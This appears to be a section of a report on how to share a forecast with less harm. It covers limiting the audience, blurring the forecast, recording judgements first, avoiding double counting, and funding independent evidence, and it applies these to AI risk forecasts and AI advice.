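Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the company's research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published report that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. The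 published range is wide enough to be consistent with Anthropic having crossed the threshold or not, and a government with only the public report can't do much to narrow it.

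## How can a forecast be shared with less harm?

A forecaster can reduce a shared forecast's influence by sharing it with fewer people or by making it less precise. Groups can also protect the evidence that their members would otherwise neglect or stop gathering. Reducing the forecast's influence mostly makes sense when the forecast is poor, but protecting other evidence is useful even when the forecast is good.

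### Telling only some people

In Morris and Shin's contest, the forecaster either publishes the forecast or keeps quiet. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, added the option of giving it to only a share, P, of the group. People who don't have the forecast can't react to it. Those who do have it rely on it less, because it now reveals less about what the group will do. The weight they give it is

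α / [α + β(1 − rP)]

which is the weight from the second section with rP in place of r. The best share for the group to inform is

P = (α + β) / (3rβ)

or everyone, if this comes to more than 1. The table again uses r = 3/4 and β = 1.

| Forecast's precision (α) | Welfare if nobody receives it | Welfare if everyone does | Best share to inform | Welfare at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | −1 | −1.33 | 1/2 | −0.96 |
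| 1/2 | −1 | −1 | 2/3 | −0.83 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.68 | 8/9 | −0.67 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.22 | Everyone | −0.22 |

In the first row, publishing the forecast to everyone does more harm than withholding it, but giving it to half the group does slightly better than either. The benefit of restricting the audience is largest when α is 1/2 and almost disappears once the forecast is as precise as private evidence. For the five governments, whose own evidence typically misses by 20 points, restricting the audience helps only if the forecast typically misses by more than about 18 points. Their forecast typically misses by 10, so all five governments should receive it.

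If the forecaster can choose the audience, a more accurate forecast always raises welfare. Cornand and Heinemann therefore recommend giving the best available forecast to fewer people rather than a worse one to everyone.

The two halves of the group score very differently, which the average doesn't show. In the first row, people who receive the forecast score −0.46 on accuracy and the matching contest combined, while those left out score −1.46. The excluded half would have scored higher if everyone had received the forecast, and higher still if nobody had.

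Leaks are the other problem. In a 2006 draft, Cornand and Heinemann argue that leaks may be less damaging than they seem, because recipients of the forecast have an advantage over others and don't want everyone to have it. The few who would gain by passing it on also have a reason to shift the number towards their own choice, so others should trust a leaked version less. But when the forecast is more precise than private evidence, recipients would prefer an even smaller audience than is best for the group. Governments with early access to an AI company's forecasts might likewise press the company to keep others out.

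These arguments hold only if people compete to match the group's average. If everyone benefits from being close to that average, it is always best to inform the whole group, and insiders have good reason to share what they know. Restricting the audience is also impossible when anyone can ask the same chatbot.

### Telling everyone less precisely

A forecaster could instead add a different random error to the forecast each person receives. In practice, the forecaster might issue a vague statement that each government interprets in its own way. The errors have to differ, because an extra error that everyone shared would only make the forecast worse.

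Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, proved that blurring the forecast has the same effect on welfare as informing a share P, if the variance of each person's extra error is

[(1 − P) / P] × (1/α + 1/β)

For the first row of the table above, this is 9. When half the group has the forecast, that half gives it a weight of 1/6 and the others give it none, so the average weight is 1/12. When everyone has the blurred version, they all give it a weight of 1/12. The total error is the same in both cases, although its sources differ.

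| Contribution to the mean squared miss | Half receive the exact forecast | Everyone receives a blurred one |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in private evidence | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| The forecast's own error | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| The blur | 0 | 0.063 |
| Total | 0.958 | 0.958 |

Baeriswyl and Cornand then compared the methods in an experiment with 126 people, mostly students in Strasbourg, who played a matching game in groups of seven with r at 0.85. For 84 of them, the private and public hints were equally accurate. They played 15 rounds of each version.

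| Who received the public hint | Average weight on it | Weight in theory | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.68 | 0.87 | 306 |
| Five of the seven | 0.48 | 0.50 | 171 |
| All seven, each with a different extra error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 180 |

Both methods reduced reliance on the public hint by about the same amount, but not quite for the reasons in the theory. When only five players had the hint, they gave it a weight of 0.67, almost the same as when everyone had it. They seem to have ignored that two players lacked it, so the average weight fell mainly because those two couldn't use it. With the blurred hint, many players chose the midpoint between their two hints, which happened to be the right answer. In the other six groups, the public hint was less accurate and the midpoint was no longer right, but players chose it even more often.

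As the theory predicted, payoffs fell because this game, like the settings where full publicity is best, rewarded players for matching. The two players without the hint averaged −75 points, compared with 270 for the five who had it.

Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer blurring because it treats everyone alike and because the press would quickly spread a forecast given to a few, but they admit that a number is hard to blur. They suggest that a central bank could publish a wider range around its inflation forecast, but if everyone reads the range the same way, they will still share the same error. Governments could also remove much of the blur by comparing notes. Chatbots already vary their answers somewhat, but a user can average out that variation by asking several times. Nobody can score a vague forecast afterwards, which would be a serious drawback in a field where forecasters' records are already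 so thin.

### Who needs to know?

Who receives a forecast can matter, as well as how many people receive it. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, matching others has real value, but people differ in whom they want to match. Suppose governments B and C are close allies that each give a weight of 0.95 to matching the other. Government A gives 0.4 to matching B and the rest to getting the facts right. Each government's private evidence is nine times as precise as the public forecast, so the forecast should get a weight of only 10% in estimating the facts.

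B and C give the forecast a weight of 69%, because each knows that the other will rely on it too, while A gives it 35%. The forecast raises B's and C's payoffs from −1.95 to −0.40 each, but lowers A's from −1.40 to −1.54, because B's choices are now much further from the facts and A can't stay close to both. If at least 23 governments were in A's position, their combined losses would outweigh B and C's combined gains.

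A government like A might also keep a finding to itself because its neighbours would overreact, even when sharing it would help the group overall. In a three-member network like this one, A can lose from a public forecast only if private evidence is more than about four times as precise as the forecast.

Murayama (2020), in *Social Value of Information in Networked Economies*, asks whom to inform if the only aim is to keep choices close to the facts. When every member is linked only to one central member, it is best to inform either everyone or everyone except the centre. Leaving out the centre gives the others less reason to follow the forecast in order to match the centre. This may be good advice for a forecaster who knows exactly who follows whom, but governments rarely reveal whom they follow, and the central government would probably object to being left out.

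### Recording judgements before people see the forecast

Another approach is to ask everyone to write down their own estimate before seeing the forecast. A government whose evidence points to 60 would record 60, then see the forecast of 40 and choose 44. Anyone collecting the estimates would know what its evidence was without having to infer it from the final choice. If the five governments did this and somebody combined their estimates correctly with the forecast, the result would typically miss by 6.7 points, compared with 8.9 for each government using only its own evidence and the forecast.

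Experiments suggest that whether people make their own decision before or after seeing an AI's advice affects how much they rely on it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that push people to think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's answers did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance the most.

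Riccardo Fogliato and co-authors compared the two orders in *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first didn't make them take longer.

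Making an estimate before seeing the forecast makes people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. A radiologist, for example, may stick to a wrong first answer. The method works best when somebody else combines the first estimates with the forecast, so that the final answer doesn't depend on how willing each person is to change their mind.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, recommends that people who are still building competence try a task themselves before using AI. It warns that in other cases this rule may only slow work down. It also predicts that teams using the same models will produce less varied solutions unless they set aside time for independent work.

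The main weakness of writing down an estimate before seeing the shared forecast is that the estimate may not be independent. An analyst may have asked a chatbot that morning or may remember last month's forecast. And if a ministry has closed its testing team, writing down its estimate first won't replace the evidence the team used to provide.

### How to avoid counting the same evidence twice

People who combine several forecasts need to know what each is based on. Suppose incident reports suggest that the right level of preparation is 70, while model tests and intelligence each suggest 40. Each source is typically off by 20 points, and their errors are unrelated.

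One forecaster averages the incident reports and the tests and publishes 55. Another averages the incident reports and the intelligence and also publishes 55. A minister who sees only these two numbers will probably settle on 55, but this counts the incident reports twice. The correct average, which counts each of the three pieces of evidence once, is 50.

The two forecasts can be combined correctly by subtracting what they share:

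(precision of A × A + precision of B × B − precision of shared × shared) / (precision of A + precision of B − precision of shared)

If each piece of evidence counts as one unit of precision, the result is (2 × 55 + 2 × 55 − 1 × 70) / (2 + 2 − 1) = 50.

In this example, double counting makes the estimate less accurate, but its larger effect is to make the minister overconfident. The simple average of the two forecasts typically misses by 12.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the correct combination, but a minister who thinks the forecasts are independent will expect a typical miss of 10. With five forecasts, each averaging the same incident reports with one new piece of evidence, the simple average would typically miss by 11 points and the correct combination by 8.2, while the minister would expect 6.3.

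Forecasters can prevent this by publishing their main sources, what each source implies on its own and how uncertain it is. A minister who knew only how much the two forecasts overlap would know to be less confident, but couldn't get from 55 to 50 without also knowing that the shared reports pointed to 70.

This takes more work than publishing one number, and some evidence is secret. A language model may also be unable to identify which of the many documents in its training data led to its answer. Readers may ignore the details anyway. In Cornand and Baeriswyl's 2014 experiment, described in the sixth section, people who only had to estimate a number gave the least accurate public hint 36% of the weight, although they knew how accurate it was and its accuracy justified only 9%.

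### One forecast, several models or local forecasters?

Combining models with different errors usually improves a forecast, but a group still has to decide who sees which model. Suppose five AI forecasts each typically miss by 10 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The five governments care only about the facts, and their own evidence is the same as before.

| What the governments receive | Each government's typical miss | Typical miss of their average choice | Typical distance between two governments |
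|---|---|---|---|
| The same forecast | 8.9 points | 8.2 points | 5.7 points |
| A different forecast each | 8.9 points | 6.4 points | 9.8 points |
| The average of all five forecasts | 7.2 points | 6.8 points | 3.7 points |

Sharing the average forecast makes each government more accurate and brings their choices closer together. Giving each government a different forecast suits a joint fund, where only the total matters, or choices that work better when they differ. Warning only some of the AI agents on the two roads helped because their choices also worked better when they differed.

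A single combined forecaster has a further weakness if it learns from its users. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* shows that an AI that updates too quickly on people's current beliefs counts its own earlier influence on those beliefs as new information. Some realistic choices of training weights improve learning across the range of networks the AI might face if it updates slowly enough, but none do above a certain speed.

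The paper also compares a single global AI with local ones, each trained on people who know about a particular topic. The local ones improve learning in every case the model covers, and replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. For AI risk, this would favour separate forecasts of cyberattacks and biological threats, each drawn from its own specialists, over one system that pools everyone's opinions. But people in the model receive no new evidence after the start and only average what they hear, so real groups might correct a global system's mistakes more easily.

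### Paying for independent evidence

If a shared forecast discourages people from gathering evidence, somebody could pay them to do it. One method, which the economist Robin Hanson developed for prediction markets, rewards people according to how much they improve the existing forecast.

One method scores analysts by how much they reduce the shared forecast's squared error. Suppose the forecast is 40 and an analyst's evidence moves it to 44. If the right level turns out to be 60, the squared error falls from 400 to 256, and the analyst earns 144 points. If it turns out to be 35, the squared error rises from 25 to 81, and the analyst loses 56 points. Someone who only repeats the forecast earns nothing. The method rewards useful disagreement without encouraging people to disagree for its own sake. But it needs known outcomes, and there are almost none for AI catastrophes.

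Governments could fund testing directly instead. In the fifth section, a forecast with a precision of 4 led each government to stop buying its own evidence, which had a precision of 1. An outside funder would have to cover 96% of the cost to keep a government buying that much evidence.

It isn't obvious that the evidence would be worth the money. If N governments shared everything they found, the group should buy evidence until

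forecast's precision + total precision of their evidence = √(N / c)

where c is the cost of one unit, set at 1 in that example. With five governments, the right-hand side is 2.2, and the forecast already provides 4. More than 16 governments would have to share the evidence before any of it was worth buying.

This changes if mistakes also harm people whose losses the ministries don't count. If the full harm is ten times what they count, the right-hand side for five governments rises to 7.1, so the group should buy about three units. The calculation also assumes that everyone knows how accurate the forecast is, and that it would stay accurate if governments stopped producing the evidence it learns from. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI risk, which strengthens the case for keeping some independent testing even when a forecast looks excellent.

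### Should regulators make AI advice less accurate?

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a more drastic remedy for the loss of general knowledge in their model. A regulator would add random errors to AI advice about people's own cases, to give people more reason to learn for themselves. In the fifth section's invented example, people who received advice with a precision of 8 were right about both questions only 28% of the time in the long run. Adding errors with a variance of 7/8 would reduce the precision to 1 and raise that figure to 65%.

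If people's effort is so sensitive to its reward that general knowledge could collapse, the best policy may have two stages. The regulator first blocks the advice until general knowledge recovers, then allows it back with a permanent cap on its accuracy. If people already know enough, the regulator can skip the first stage.

The proof measures policies by average welfare over an endless future, so a temporary ban doesn't count against a policy, however long it lasts. But people who needed good advice during the ban would be worse off. The regulator would also have to know the best level of accuracy and stop people from using uncapped models, including those they can download. Deliberately giving a patient worse advice to benefit later generations would be very hard to defend.

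Better pooling of what people learn is a much more attractive option, because in the same model it always raises welfare without making anyone's advice worse. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. Pooling may not be enough if advice keeps improving, but it makes sense to try it first.

The cap applies only to personal advice, so the model does not justify making a public forecast of the overall danger from AI less accurate.

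### Which method suits which problem?

The best way to share a forecast depends on whether a group needs its members to make the same choice, make different choices or mainly pool what they know.

| Method | Complements | Substitutes | Pooling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell only some people | Only if matching is a contest and the forecast is poor | Can stop everyone making the same choice | Leaves some people's evidence uninfluenced |
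| Blur the forecast differently for each person | As above, but fairer | Spreads choices at some cost in accuracy | Poor fit, since it discards information |
| Record judgements first | Little effect on whether final choices match | Shows where people disagree | Very good fit |
| Publish sources, uncertainty and overlap | Works if a clear headline number comes with them | Helps people divide up the work | Very good fit |
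| Use several models | Share their average | Give people different forecasts | Publish each forecast as well as the average |
| Pay for independent evidence | Can pull choices apart unless people share what they find | Good fit, especially for research | Very good fit if many people benefit |
| Cap the accuracy of personal advice | No direct benefit | No direct benefit | Last resort, after better pooling |
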